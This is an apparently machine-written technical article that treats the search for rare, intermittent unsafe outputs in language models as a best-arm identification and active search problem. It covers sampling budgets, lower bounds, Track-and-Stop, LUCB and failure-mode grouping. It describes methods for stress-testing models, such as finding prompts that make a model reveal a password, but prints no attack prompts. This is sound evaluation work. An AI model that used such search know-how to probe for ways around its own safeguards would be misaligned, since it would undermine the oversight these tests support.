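# Best-arm identification and active search as models for finding model failures with few evaluations

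## The tester's problem as a bandit or an active search

Testing an AI model for rare failures is a search problem. Suppose a tester has 10,000 test cases, each a single input to the model, and 20 of them can make the model do something it should not, such as give out a customer's password. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the failures are intermittent. Each of the 20 bad cases fails on 5% of runs, and the other 9,980 never fail. The tester must run a bad case 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Since nobody knows beforehand which cases are bad, a full check takes 590,000 runs, but the tester can pay for only 20,000.

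An even split of that money gives two runs per case. Each bad case then has just under a 10% chance of showing its failure, so the tester should expect to catch about two of the 20. Two bodies of theory deal with searches like this one. Best-arm identification is the study of how many noisy trials it takes to find the option with the highest mean. Active search is the problem of finding members of a rare class when each check is expensive and a probability model links the candidates.

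The numbers above are invented, but *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports the same pattern in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. The study ran each model on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, first five times per prompt and then, in a separate round, 150 times. Qwen's overall share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma, the share stayed at 0.63% while the count rose from 84 to 290. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average but far too few to find all the prompts that contributed to it. Running each prompt 150 times took 854,100 responses per model, and a prompt that fails on 1% of runs would still show no failure about 22% of the time.

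### The bandit version

A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms, each of which gives a random result when tried. In testing, an arm is usually a test case. Each pull of the arm is one evaluation, in which the tester runs the model on the case once and a judge (a person, a program or another model) marks the output 1 for a failure or 0 otherwise. The failure rate of case i, written μᵢ, is the probability that a single run gives a 1. This is the arm's mean, which the tester never sees directly.

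The judge's errors also affect that number. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out that if the judge is itself random, the rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline and not the model alone. In the AIRBench study, one author scored 200 responses by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 80% of them.

Let μ* be the highest failure rate in the pool. The gap of case i, Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, is how far its failure rate falls below that maximum. In the example, the gap is 0.05 for each of the 9,980 harmless cases and zero for the 20 bad ones. A search needs many runs when the gaps are small, for example to tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 4%.

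A strategy for such a search has three parts: a sampling rule for which case to run next, a stopping rule for when to stop, and a recommendation rule for which case to report (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014, *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*). The tester can aim for reliability in one of two ways. With fixed confidence, the tester picks an error probability δ, say 5%, and keeps running cases until the answer is wrong with probability at most δ, whatever the failure rates are. The sample complexity is the expected number of evaluations this takes. With a fixed budget, the tester sets the number of evaluations in advance and tries to make the error probability as small as that number allows. Someone with money for 20,000 runs has a fixed budget, but they can use fixed-confidence theory to work out how many runs a guarantee would require.

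The problem predates the word "bandit" and, according to Hong, Fan and Luo's *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020), arose around 1950 in agricultural and clinical trials. Statisticians had tests for whether several grains gave the same mean yield, or several drugs the same benefit. When a test rejected equality, they wanted to know which grain or drug was best, and the study of that question became known as ranking and selection. Field trials were slow, so the early procedures took samples in a few large batches. From the 1990s, computer simulation made it easy to take one sample at a time and use the results to choose the next. The classic procedures handled fewer than 500 alternatives. Work on tens of thousands, the scale of a test suite, is much more recent.

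Early bandit theory tried to minimize cumulative regret, the total loss during a trial, because in a medical trial of a severe disease every patient who gets the worse treatment is a loss. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts this with the development of a cosmetic cream, where a test phase comes first and only the formula that goes on sale matters. Testing a good formula uses as many resources as testing a bad one, so the right measure of success is simple regret, the difference between the best option's mean and the mean of the option finally chosen. The paper proves that the two aims conflict, since the smaller the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the larger its simple regret can be in the worst case. Testing a model is like developing the cream, because a clean run uses as many resources as a failing one and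 the tester gains nothing by making the model fail repeatedly on a known case.

Researchers in ranking and selection usually assume that results are normally distributed with unknown variance. Those in best-arm identification tend to assume that results are bounded, or have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. A mark of 0 or 1 is bounded, so the bandit theorems apply to it without modification.

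### The active-search version

Active search starts from a finite pool in which some unknown items belong to a rare class. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) call these items targets in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*. The searcher checks one item at a time, learns whether it is a target (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and can check only a fixed number of items. The final score is the number of targets found, which is the sum of the y's. For the tester, the pool is the 10,000 test cases, and a target is a case that makes the model fail.

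Active search differs from a bandit in its probability model. The searcher starts with a prior over the labels of the whole pool and, after each result, uses the model to update the probability that each untested item is a target. If a request in Polish for a password succeeds, the other Polish requests become more likely to be targets. The theory assumes that the model is given and covers how to use it.

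Drug discovery is the standard application of active search. A laboratory has a large library of compounds, a few of which are active against a disease, and testing each one is expensive. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, note that modern screening equipment handles 96 or more compounds at once, so a chemist often has to choose a whole batch before seeing any of its results. Testers who run models in parallel have the same constraint. Other applications include fraud detection and product recommendation. In all of these, a hit is valuable in itself, whereas in pure exploration the trials serve only to inform a final recommendation.

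Active search assumes that one question settles an item's label permanently, but a language model that fails a test case 5% of the time will usually pass it on a single run. A tester can avoid this problem by switching off the model's randomness, but users may never encounter the model in that setting. Another way is to define a target as a case that fails at least once in 59 runs. Each question then takes up to 59 evaluations, so 20,000 evaluations cover about 340 questions. If the tester picked those 340 cases at random, they would contain 0.7 targets on average, fewer than the two that the even split of two runs per case should catch. The probability model has to choose about three times better than chance to match the even split.

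Garnett and colleagues also treat active surveying, the related problem of estimating how many targets the pool contains. For the tester, that number divided by the size of the pool is the prevalence of failing cases, 0.2% in the example. The best questions for measuring prevalence generally differ from the best ones for finding failures.

### What counts as an arm

The most literal choice is to make each prompt an arm. Kher and colleagues do this, and count one response from the system plus the judge's yes-or-no label as a pull. Their arms include 100 harmful requests that a model ought to refuse and 15 household tasks that an AI agent carries out in a simulated home, each a long chain of actions. When a test case is a whole scenario like this, a single pull may take minutes and cost dollars, so careful allocation is most useful there.

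A tester can also make each topic an arm and draw a new prompt from the topic at every pull. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026), a search system for finding weaknesses in language models, does something close to this. It grows a tree of test cases and records, for every node, how many new cases the search has generated from there and how many of them the model failed. The ratio of failures to cases estimates the chance that the next case generated from that node will also be a failure. The generator in *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026), Google DeepMind's evaluation framework, also samples a topic first, then a specific test case, to avoid producing one kind of failure over and over.

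Grouping cases by topic can help the tester find many more of the bad ones. Suppose the 10,000 cases fall into 50 topics of 200, and all 20 bad cases are in one topic, which gives that topic a failure rate of 0.5%. If the tester divides half the budget evenly, each topic gets 200 runs, and there is a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in the bad topic. If a failure appears, the tester can use the remaining 10,000 runs on that topic's 200 prompts, 50 for each, which is enough to expose 18 of the 20 bad cases. But if the bad cases are scattered over many topics, a case's topic is almost no help in finding them, and the gain disappears.

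A topic's failure rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether a failure is reproducible. A topic of 100 prompts has a failure rate of 1% if one prompt always fails and the rest never fail, or if every prompt fails once in a hundred runs. In the first case the tester ends up with a prompt that reproduces the failure on demand, but in the second, a prompt that failed once will almost certainly pass when the tester runs it again.

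An arm can also be a hypothesis about behaviour, such as "the model gives riskier medical advice when the user claims to be a nurse". A pull is then one conversation that could support the hypothesis. The closest worked example is a genetics study discussed in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019), in which biologists screened 13,071 fruit-fly genes for those that inhibit the replication of a virus. Each gene is an arm, representing the hypothesis that it has this effect. The biologists made about 38,000 measurements, or roughly three per gene, which is only slightly more than the tester's two runs per case. Other laboratories that repeated the procedure got different lists of genes.

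Finally, whole models can be arms. The goal is then to find which of several models does best on a benchmark, and each pull tests one model on one benchmark item. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) treats ranking models as a problem related to best-arm identification, with the complication that the i-th pulls of two models are correlated. The mathematics is largely the same, but this is model selection, not a search for failures. Much of the writing on "bandits for LLM evaluation" is about model selection, and the savings in evaluations reported there do not carry over to a tester who has one model and 10,000 prompts.

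### What the search should return

"Find the failures" can mean several things, and they require vastly different numbers of evaluations. In the table, τ is a failure-rate threshold that the tester chooses, and ε is a tolerance. A case is failing if its failure rate is above τ.

| What the tester wants | Formal problem | Standard for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The worst case | Best-arm identification | The reported case has failure rate μ* |
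| A nearly worst case | Identification of an ε-good arm | Its failure rate is within ε of μ* |
| Any failing case | Good-arm identification | Its failure rate is at least τ |
| To know whether a failing case exists | Sequential test of the highest mean | The yes or no is right about whether μ* exceeds τ |
| All failing cases | Thresholding bandit | The list has every case above τ + ε and none below τ − ε |
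| As many failures as possible | Active search | Score: the number of targets found |
| Failures of many kinds | Multiclass active search | Score: targets found, with less credit for each repeat of a kind |

Finding the single worst case is the classic goal, but it is often a poor one for testing. In the example, the 20 bad cases tie at 5%, so there is no single worst case to identify. Near-ties cause almost as much trouble. Hong and colleagues show why no procedure can guarantee a set reliability in picking the winner, however close the runner-up is. As two means approach each other, the evidence for either answer becomes the same, so one of the two error probabilities has to grow. The statistician Robert Bechhofer dealt with this in 1954 by setting an indifference zone, the smallest difference in means worth detecting.

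That idea has led to two kinds of guarantee. Under the first, a procedure finds the best arm, but only in pools where that arm leads all others by at least the width of the zone. Under the second, it finds an arm within that distance of the best in every pool. The second guarantee is stronger, and some procedures satisfy the first without satisfying it. A tester can't know whether the worst test case leads by a clear margin, so only the second guarantee is of much use.

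Another problem with both of the top rows is that best-arm identification names the case with the highest failure rate even if that rate is only one in a million. Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017), in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, made the corresponding point about advertising: the best-selling item is not worth an email if hardly anyone buys it. They proposed good-arm identification, which compares each arm with a fixed threshold. The algorithm reports each arm once it has enough evidence that the arm's mean reaches the threshold, and stops once it has enough evidence that no such arms remain. Ties at the top are not a problem, since either of two tied arms will do. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson study a version in which the searcher wants only k such arms rather than all of them.

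Sometimes the tester only needs to know whether any case in the pool has a failure rate above a given level. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (2018) treats the mirror image of this question, whether the lowest of several means is below a given level. The best way to allocate samples differs greatly depending on whether the true answer is yes or no. This makes sense for testing, because a single bad case is enough to prove a yes, while a no has to hold for every case in the pool.

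Finding all failing cases requires a verdict on each of the 10,000. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare the search for the top few arms to a contest and this problem to an exam, which everyone above the pass mark passes. How hard an arm is to judge now depends on its distance from the threshold, not its gap to the worst case. Mistakes within ε of the threshold are not counted. ProEval defines failure discovery similarly, as finding every input whose score is at or above a threshold, but the score may measure how severe an error is rather than how often it occurs.

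Kher and colleagues instead want to estimate a number for the whole pool, either the lowest rate of good behaviour on any prompt or the count of prompts whose rate passes a threshold. A tester can be fairly sure that about 20 prompts are bad without knowing which ones.

The choice of problem should depend on how the failures will be used. If one failing case is enough to hold back a release, good-arm identification is the right problem, and the tester wastes money by ranking the failures. A developer who will train the model on the failures found wants many of them and needs no guarantee about the rest, so active search is the right problem. People who have to vouch for the model afterwards want all the failing cases, and this is the one goal that the tester with 20,000 runs cannot meet without assuming a lot about how the cases are related.

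### Failure cases and failure modes

Twenty failures may be twenty separate problems or one problem in twenty wordings. The ProbeLLM paper by Huang, Jiang and colleagues defines a failure case as a single test instance on which the model gives an incorrect output, and a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failure cases that share an error mechanism. Ten failed chemistry questions are therefore not a single mode if five come from misread units and five from invented facts. So ProbeLLM groups failures using a text that combines the question with a description of the error, rather than the question alone.

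A failure case in this sense also differs slightly from a failing case, because one bad output shows only that the failure rate is above zero, provided the judge was right, and not that it is above τ.

The distinction changes how a search should score its finds. Plain active search gives one point per target, so ten finds score ten points whether they come from one mode or ten. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) divides the targets into classes and gives each additional find in a class less credit, with a default class score of log(m + 1) for m finds. Ten finds in one class then score 2.4, five in each of two classes 3.6, and one in each of ten classes 6.9. The ProbeLLM paper suggests a cruder rule with a similar effect: each failure adds one point, up to a cap for each mode.

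To apply either rule, a tester must know which failures belong together. In Nguyen and Garnett's setting, the classes exist beforehand and each query reveals the item's class. A tester rarely has predefined classes of failures. ProbeLLM forms its modes after the search, by clustering the failures and having a language model describe each cluster, so the number of modes found depends partly on the clustering.

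### Two independence assumptions

The word "independent" refers to two different assumptions in this field. One is that, given an arm's failure rate μᵢ, the results of earlier runs of that arm do not change the chance that the next run fails. The bandit models described above include this assumption. Broadwater and Broadwater use it to write the chance of n clean runs in a row as (1 − μᵢ)ⁿ, and the figure of 59 runs at the start of this section also depends on it.

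The other assumption is that the arms are unstructured, meaning that results on one arm give no information about the mean of another. People often call such arms "independent" too, but here the word refers to the failure rates, not the runs. Kher and colleagues explicitly adopt this assumption as a practical starting point and mention modelling the links between prompts as an alternative. They describe their knowledge of each prompt's rate by a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with parameters α and β. After n runs of which r show the behaviour, the parameters become α + r and β + n − r. The formula uses no results from other prompts, so sixty failures on near-copies of a prompt would leave the estimate for that prompt unchanged. The classical theory, which has no priors, instead requires a guarantee to hold for every combination of means, so learning one mean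 rules out no values for the others.

Either assumption can hold without the other. Broadwater and Broadwater treat repeated runs as independent draws but use a prompt's wording, and its similarity to prompts that have already failed, to predict whether it will fail. Active search does not assume that arms are unstructured, because its probability model uses results from tested items to predict untested ones.

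## Proving which test case fails most often

Suppose a tester has 1,000 test cases, one of which fails on 20% of runs while each of the others fails on 5%. The tester wants to identify the worst case and accepts a 5% risk of getting it wrong (δ = 0.05). This is fixed-confidence best-arm identification, and every reliable method needs at least about 28,000 evaluations on average. Nearly all of these are runs of the other 999 cases.

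"Reliable" here means that the method is right at least 95% of the time in every pool that has a single worst case. The condition covers every such pool because the tester doesn't know the failure rates beforehand. Without it the problem would be trivial. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that, for any particular set of rates, a policy that always picks the arm that is best under those rates is right without a single trial, although it gets other pools wrong.

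### The minimum number of runs

We can find the minimum number of runs by comparing the real pool with an imaginary one in which one of the 5% cases, say number 417, has a failure rate slightly above 20%. Case 417 is the worst case in the imaginary pool, so a reliable method has to pick it at least 95% of the time there, but at most 5% of the time in the real pool. The two pools differ only in how often case 417 fails, so the method has to run that case enough times to tell them apart.

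Each run of case 417 gives some evidence about which pool is the real one. The usual measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is in each pool. A pass has probability 0.95 in the real pool and 0.80 in the altered one, so it counts log(0.95/0.80) = 0.172 in favour of the real pool (all logarithms here are natural). A failure is four times likelier in the altered pool, so it counts log 4 = 1.386 against. In the real pool 95% of runs are passes, and the average evidence per run is 0.95 × 0.172 − 0.05 × 1.386 = 0.094. This average is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two failure rates. For any rates x and y it is

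kl(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The method's answer depends only on the results it has seen, so it can't distinguish the two pools any better than those results do. Kaufmann and colleagues turn this into a lemma. For any event, such as "the method names case 417", the relative entropy between its probabilities in the two pools is at most the expected number of runs of the altered case times the relative entropy per run. The lemma holds even if the method decides as it goes which case to run and when to stop.

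For a reliable method the two probabilities are at most δ and at least 1 − δ, so the relative entropy between them is at least kl(δ, 1 − δ), which is 2.65 when δ is 0.05. On average, then, the method must run case 417 at least

kl(δ, 1 − δ) / kl(μₐ, μ*) = 2.65 / 0.094 ≈ 28.2

times, where μₐ is the failure rate of the case and μ* is the highest rate in the pool.

The minimum for case 417 applies to each of the 999 cases, for a total of about 28,180 runs. A similar argument, in which the worst case's failure rate is lowered to just under 5%, gives a minimum of 19 runs for that case and brings the total to about 28,200. Kaufmann and colleagues' published theorem replaces kl(δ, 1 − δ) with log(1/(2.4δ)), which is simpler but smaller and would give a minimum of only about 22,600 runs.

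Lowering the error probability δ from 5% to 0.1% raises kl(δ, 1 − δ) from 2.65 to 6.89, so a fiftyfold reduction in risk multiplies the minimum expected number of evaluations by only 2.6.

### Squared gaps and rare failures

Papers on bandits usually express the number of runs needed in terms of the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all arms, where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. The squared gap comes from the relative entropy, because kl(x, y) is about (x − y)²/(2y(1 − y)) when the rates x and y are close. Halving the gap therefore leaves a quarter as much evidence per run, so the tester needs four times as many runs.

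Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved bounds of this form. In the least favourable pool of n arms, finding one within ε of the best takes on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) trials. They also proved a version for particular sets of rates, in which an arm contributes about 1/Δᵢ², but never more than 1/ε². This version establishes how the number of trials grows, but it is little help in calculating an actual number, because it requires δ to be below about 0.00004 and leaves out every arm whose mean is less than about 59% of the best arm's. In the example, 5% is a quarter of 20%, so the theorem would leave out all 999 cases and give a minimum of zero. Kaufmann and colleagues proved a bound that includes every arm in the sum and holds for any δ up to 0.15.

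Squared gaps are especially misleading when failures are rare. Suppose the worst case fails on 1% of runs and the others never fail. The gap is 0.01, so 1/Δ² is 10,000, which suggests tens of thousands of runs for each clean case. But kl(0, 0.01) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01005, so the minimum is 2.65/0.01005, about 264 runs. Fewer runs are enough because results from a case that almost never fails vary very little. For failures this rare, the number of runs needed grows with the inverse of the failure rate, not its square.

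The figure of 264 is a lower bound. The obvious procedure, which clears a case after n passes in a row, requires 299 passes, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. The bound is lower than 299 because it also allows a method to wrongly flag a clean case 5% of the time, which this procedure never does.

In the other direction, one observed failure proves that a case's failure rate is above zero, if the judge is right. The relative entropy kl(0.01, 0) is infinite because a case with a failure rate of zero can never fail. At a rate of 1%, the first failure takes 100 runs on average. Ruling out a 1% failure rate, by contrast, takes hundreds of passes, and even then the rate could be 0.1%.

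Because of this asymmetry, proving which case is worst takes many runs when failures are rare in the pool. Suppose that in the earlier pool of 10,000 cases, one case fails on 5% of runs and the rest never fail. Proving that this case is the worst takes at least 52 runs of each clean case, or about 517,000 in all, but the tester has only 20,000.

### Dividing the runs between cases

One can prove a slightly higher minimum than 28,200. That figure came from changing one case at a time, but we can also imagine a pool in which the worst case's failure rate drops from 20% to 19.5% and case 417's rises just past it. If the method had run the worst case only 19 times, it would have almost no evidence against that drop. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, therefore consider all the pools with a different worst case at once.

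Let wₐ be the share of all runs that go to case a, and let λ be an imaginary pool in which case a has failure rate λₐ. The average evidence per run against λ is the sum of wₐ kl(μₐ, λₐ) over all cases. The hardest pool to rule out is the one for which this sum is smallest, so the best shares are those that make the smallest sum as large as possible:

1/T*(μ) = max over w of [ min over λ of Σₐ wₐ kl(μₐ, λₐ) ].

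Garivier and Kaufmann call T*(μ) the characteristic time of the problem. They prove that every reliable method needs at least T*(μ) × kl(δ, 1 − δ) runs on average.

The formula can be computed even though it covers infinitely many imaginary pools, because only one pool per rival matters. The hardest pool to rule out for a given rival moves the worst case and the rival to a common rate, the average of their rates weighted by their shares of the runs, and changes nothing else. Each rival therefore has one number, which measures how easy it is to rule out. At the best shares these numbers are all equal, because if one rival were easier to rule out than the others, the tester could move some of its runs to other cases. Finding the shares then requires solving one equation with one unknown.

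In the example, the characteristic time is about 11,200, which raises the minimum to about 29,700 runs. The best division gives about 790 runs to the worst test case and 29 to each of the others. The worst case gets so many more because all 999 comparisons use its results. With an even split, the minimum would be about 48,500 runs, so knowing the best division exactly saves about 40% of the runs.

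The shares can be more uneven when the gaps vary. For four arms with means of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, Garivier and Kaufmann calculate shares of about 42%, 39%, 14% and 6%, so most of the samples go toward separating the top two.

### Track-and-Stop

The best shares depend on the failure rates, which are what the tester is trying to learn. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, deals with this by recalculating the shares after every run. In one version it repeats these steps:

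1. Estimate each case's failure rate as the fraction of its runs that failed.
2. Calculate the best shares as if these estimates were correct.
3. Run the case that is furthest behind its share. If any case has had fewer than √t − K/2 runs, where t is the number of runs so far and K the number of cases, run the least-tried case instead.
4. Stop and name the leading case if the evidence for it is strong enough against every rival.

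The second rule in step 3 forces runs to guard against bad luck. A case with a 20% failure rate will pass all of its first ten runs about 11% of the time. Its estimated failure rate is then zero, and without forced runs the algorithm might stop running it and never correct the estimate. Garivier and Kaufmann found that the forced runs rarely matter in practice, but when the second- and third-best arms are equal, an algorithm without them might never stop.

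With 1,000 cases, though, √t − K/2 is negative until 250,000 runs, so this precaution has no effect in a search of 30,000. Another version of the algorithm guarantees every case a minimum share of the runs from the start. For 1,000 cases, this is about 0.05%, half of an even split. This version seems safer for a large pool.

Step 4 uses a likelihood-ratio test. For the leader a and a rival b, the algorithm finds the failure rates that best fit the results if a is at least as bad as b, and those that fit best if b is at least as bad as a. Since a has the higher observed rate, the second fit gives both cases the same rate, which is simply the rate μ̂ₐᵦ in their combined results. The difference in fit is

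Z = Nₐ kl(μ̂ₐ, μ̂ₐᵦ) + Nᵦ kl(μ̂ᵦ, μ̂ₐᵦ),

where N is the number of runs of a case and μ̂ its observed failure rate. The algorithm stops once Z is above a threshold for every rival. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that log(2t(K − 1)/δ) is a safe threshold for pass-or-fail results, whatever rule chose the runs.

They also prove that Track-and-Stop is optimal, but only in the limit as δ goes to zero. At δ = 0.05 with 1,000 cases, the safe threshold after 30,000 runs is about 21, eight times the 2.65 in the lower bound. Even with perfect shares from the start, Z would not reach the threshold until around 259,000 runs, nine times the minimum. The extra runs come from the factors t and K inside the logarithm, which matter less as δ shrinks but dominate at the error levels most testers would choose.

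The proved threshold is probably too cautious. Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations suggested that even log((log t + 1)/δ) is stricter than necessary, though they had not proved it safe. With this threshold, the same calculation gives about 61,500 runs, but a tester who uses it relies on simulations of small pools rather than a guarantee.

### Successive elimination and LUCB

Older methods are simpler and don't calculate shares at all. In successive elimination, which Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) analyse in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the tester runs every remaining case once per round. After round t, the tester drops each case whose observed failure rate is at least 2αₜ below the leader's, where

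αₜ = √(log(c n t²/δ) / t),

n is the number of cases and c is a constant slightly above 4. The search ends when one case is left. The margin αₜ is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every observed rate stays within αₜ of the true rate in every round. As long as this holds, the true worst case is never more than 2αₜ behind the leader and survives to the end.

The method works for any set of rates with a single highest one, but it needs a very large number of evaluations when failures are rare. In the example, 2αₜ has to shrink to about 0.15 before the method eliminates the 5% cases. That takes roughly 5,000 rounds and about five million evaluations, compared with a theoretical minimum of under 30,000.

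Much of the waste comes from the inequality behind αₜ, which allows for as much randomness in a case that fails 5% of the time as in one that fails half the time. After 100 runs without a failure, αₜ is 0.45, while an upper limit based on relative entropy, with the same logarithm, would be 0.19. Relative-entropy limits, like those in the KL-Racing algorithm in Garivier and Kaufmann's comparison, are therefore a better choice when using elimination to test a model for rare failures.

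LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds) concentrates its runs on the test cases that could still be the one that fails most often. Jamieson and Nowak describe the rule in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*. After running every case once, the algorithm runs two cases per round: the leader, which has the highest observed failure rate, and the challenger, which has the highest upper confidence limit among the rest. It stops when the leader's lower limit is above the challenger's upper limit. A case with few runs has a wide confidence interval and therefore a high upper limit, so it will eventually become the challenger, and the algorithm needs no separate rule to force exploration.

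Garivier and Kaufmann compared the methods in 3,000 simulated searches per pool, with δ = 0.1. The first pool has the four arms described above, and the second has five arms with means of 30%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%. KL-LUCB is a version of LUCB with relative-entropy limits, and Chernoff-Racing is an elimination method that uses the likelihood-ratio test from Track-and-Stop.

| Method | Average runs, first pool | Average runs, second pool |
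|---|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Chernoff-Racing | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| KL-LUCB | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| KL-Racing | 9,590 | 3,334 |

Chernoff-Racing nearly matches Track-and-Stop in the first pool, so the stopping test accounts for much of the improvement there, rather than how the runs are divided among the arms. An elimination method has to run its last two arms equally often. This adds few runs in the first pool, where the best shares for the top two arms are almost equal, but more in the second, where the leader should get 34% of the runs and the runner-up 25%.

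Both pools are tiny, and all the means are at least 18%. One of Jamieson and Nowak's simulations is closer to the tester's problem, with a single arm at 25% and all the others at zero. For large pools of this kind, the best method was a relative of LUCB that runs only the arm with the highest upper limit and uses an additional stopping test. LUCB did best over all their simulations. Exponential-gap elimination has the best possible growth rate in theory, but it barely beat running the arms in rotation because the constants in its formula are so large. A tester choosing between methods should simulate them on a pool with realistic failure rates, since the theorems mostly describe growth rates and give little indication of how many runs are needed at a given size.

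### Ties

These calculations assume that one case fails strictly more often than the rest. Suppose the worst case fails on 20% of runs and a second case fails on 19.9%. The relative entropy between the two rates is about 0.000003, so each case needs at least 845,000 runs, and the tester uses about 1.7 million evaluations to detect a difference too small to matter. If the two rates are exactly equal, the relative entropy is zero and the minimum number of runs is infinite.

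A tester who accepts any case within ε of the worst needs fewer runs, and Kaufmann and colleagues adapt their bound to that goal. A clean case's failure rate in the imaginary pool must now rise to μ* + ε, because after a smaller increase the original answer would still be acceptable. With ε = 0.05, the rate rises from 5% to 25%. This larger change is easier to detect, so the minimum for the original example falls from about 28,200 runs to 18,400. A second case that fails on 19.9% of runs adds only a few hundred runs to the minimum.

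Truong (2025), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, studies exact ties when the tester knows the number of arms, M, that share first place. Standard algorithms can waste runs trying to separate arms that are equally good. Truong changes the stopping test of Track-and-Stop so that it compares a group of M leaders with each arm outside the group, but doesn't compare the leaders with one another. Once the evidence is strong enough, the algorithm picks a member of the group at random. The paper gives a new lower bound for this problem and proves that the algorithm reaches it as δ goes to zero.

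The derivation of the bound seems to have a gap. It raises a single outside arm above all M leaders, which leaves a pool with one best arm, but the theorem covers only pools with exactly M best arms. In any case, a tester rarely knows how many test cases tie for worst. Truong contrasts the result with earlier work by Degenne and Koolen, whose "sticky" version of Track-and-Stop allows for several correct answers without knowing their number. That version is closer to what a tester who sets a tolerance faces.

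### Why the cost grows with the pool

The minimum number of runs is a sum with one term for each case. When arms are unstructured, every case needs enough runs of its own to show that it isn't the worst. Another 1,000 cases with a 5% failure rate would add another 28,000 runs to the minimum, even if the tester had already found the worst case by luck.

Most of these runs are needed only because the tester doesn't know the highest failure rate. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also studied the problem when the best arm's mean is known in advance. Their policy picks a candidate with a quick, fairly unreliable search, then tries that candidate many times. If its observed mean is close enough to the known maximum, the policy stops. Otherwise it starts again. The expected number of trials is on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε², compared with n log(1/δ)/ε² when the maximum is unknown. The tester still has to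 search all n cases, but runs the extra trials needed for high confidence only on the candidate. An external report that some case in the pool fails 20% of the time would therefore help even if it didn't name the case. A tester who only wants some case above a fixed failure rate has a similar advantage.

The guarantee also applies only to the cases on the list. If the method names case 12, the tester can be 95% confident that none of the other 999 fails more often under the same model settings and judge. A prompt that isn't on the list might still fail every time. If the tester later adds 1,000 rewordings of the same requests, each needs about 28 runs before the claim about case 12 can cover them too.

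## Finding one failing case without proving it is the worst

A tester who needs only one failure to hold back a release needs far fewer evaluations than one who must prove which case is the worst. In the earlier pool of 10,000 cases, where 20 fail on 5% of runs, the tester can run each case once in random order, repeat the list if nothing fails, and stop at the first failure. This takes about 9,800 evaluations on average, and a budget of 20,000 is enough 87% of the time. Proving that a single 5% case is the worst in a pool of this size takes at least 517,000 evaluations.

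A larger pool doesn't necessarily make this search longer. If 40 of 20,000 cases are bad, finding the first failure takes about as many runs as before, because the share of bad cases is the same.

### Two meanings of "found"

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson distinguish two ways of counting the evaluations a search needs. The verifiable sample complexity is the number a method needs before it can prove its answer is right. The unverifiable sample complexity is the number it needs before its answer is right and stays right, even if nobody can tell when that happens.

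Finding an answer can take far fewer evaluations than proving it is right. Suppose a tester has 10,000 questions sorted from easiest to hardest, and the model answers every question correctly up to some point and fails every one after it. Binary search finds that point with 14 evaluations. But if the tester isn't sure that the failures follow this order, proving that the answer is right requires running all 10,000 questions.

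When the goal is to find a case within ε of the worst, the usual fixed-confidence guarantee is verifiable, because the method must decide when to stop and give its answer. Under Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's alternative, the method never stops. It recommends a case after every run, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all its recommendations after some point must be within ε of the worst. The tester never learns when that point was reached.

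Let n be the number of cases in the pool and m the number within ε of the worst. Proving that a case is one of these m requires running all n cases, however large m is. Finding one without proof only requires running enough cases to include one of the m. A random sample of n/m cases does so about 63% of the time, and a sample three times as large does so about 95% of the time. If 20 out of 10,000 cases are within ε of the worst, these samples contain 500 and 1,500 cases.

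A fixed threshold removes much of this difficulty. The tester can prove that a case fails on more than 1% of runs by rerunning that case alone, whereas proving that it is within one percentage point of the worst requires evidence about the whole pool. With a threshold, the tester can therefore keep the search short and still prove the result.

### The n/m lower bound

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson also prove that no method can do fundamentally better than n/m. Number the cases from the highest failure rate to the lowest, and suppose the tester wants any k of the top m. For normally distributed results with variance 1 and δ below 1/16, the expected number of runs is at least

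(1/64) × [ (k/m) Σ 1/(μ₁ − μᵢ)² − 1/(μ₁ − μₘ₊₁)² ],

where the sum covers the n − m cases outside the top m. The expectation is an average over random orderings of the pool, which rules out methods that happen to start with the right case. If the top m cases all have a rate ε above the others, the bound grows as k(n/m)/ε².

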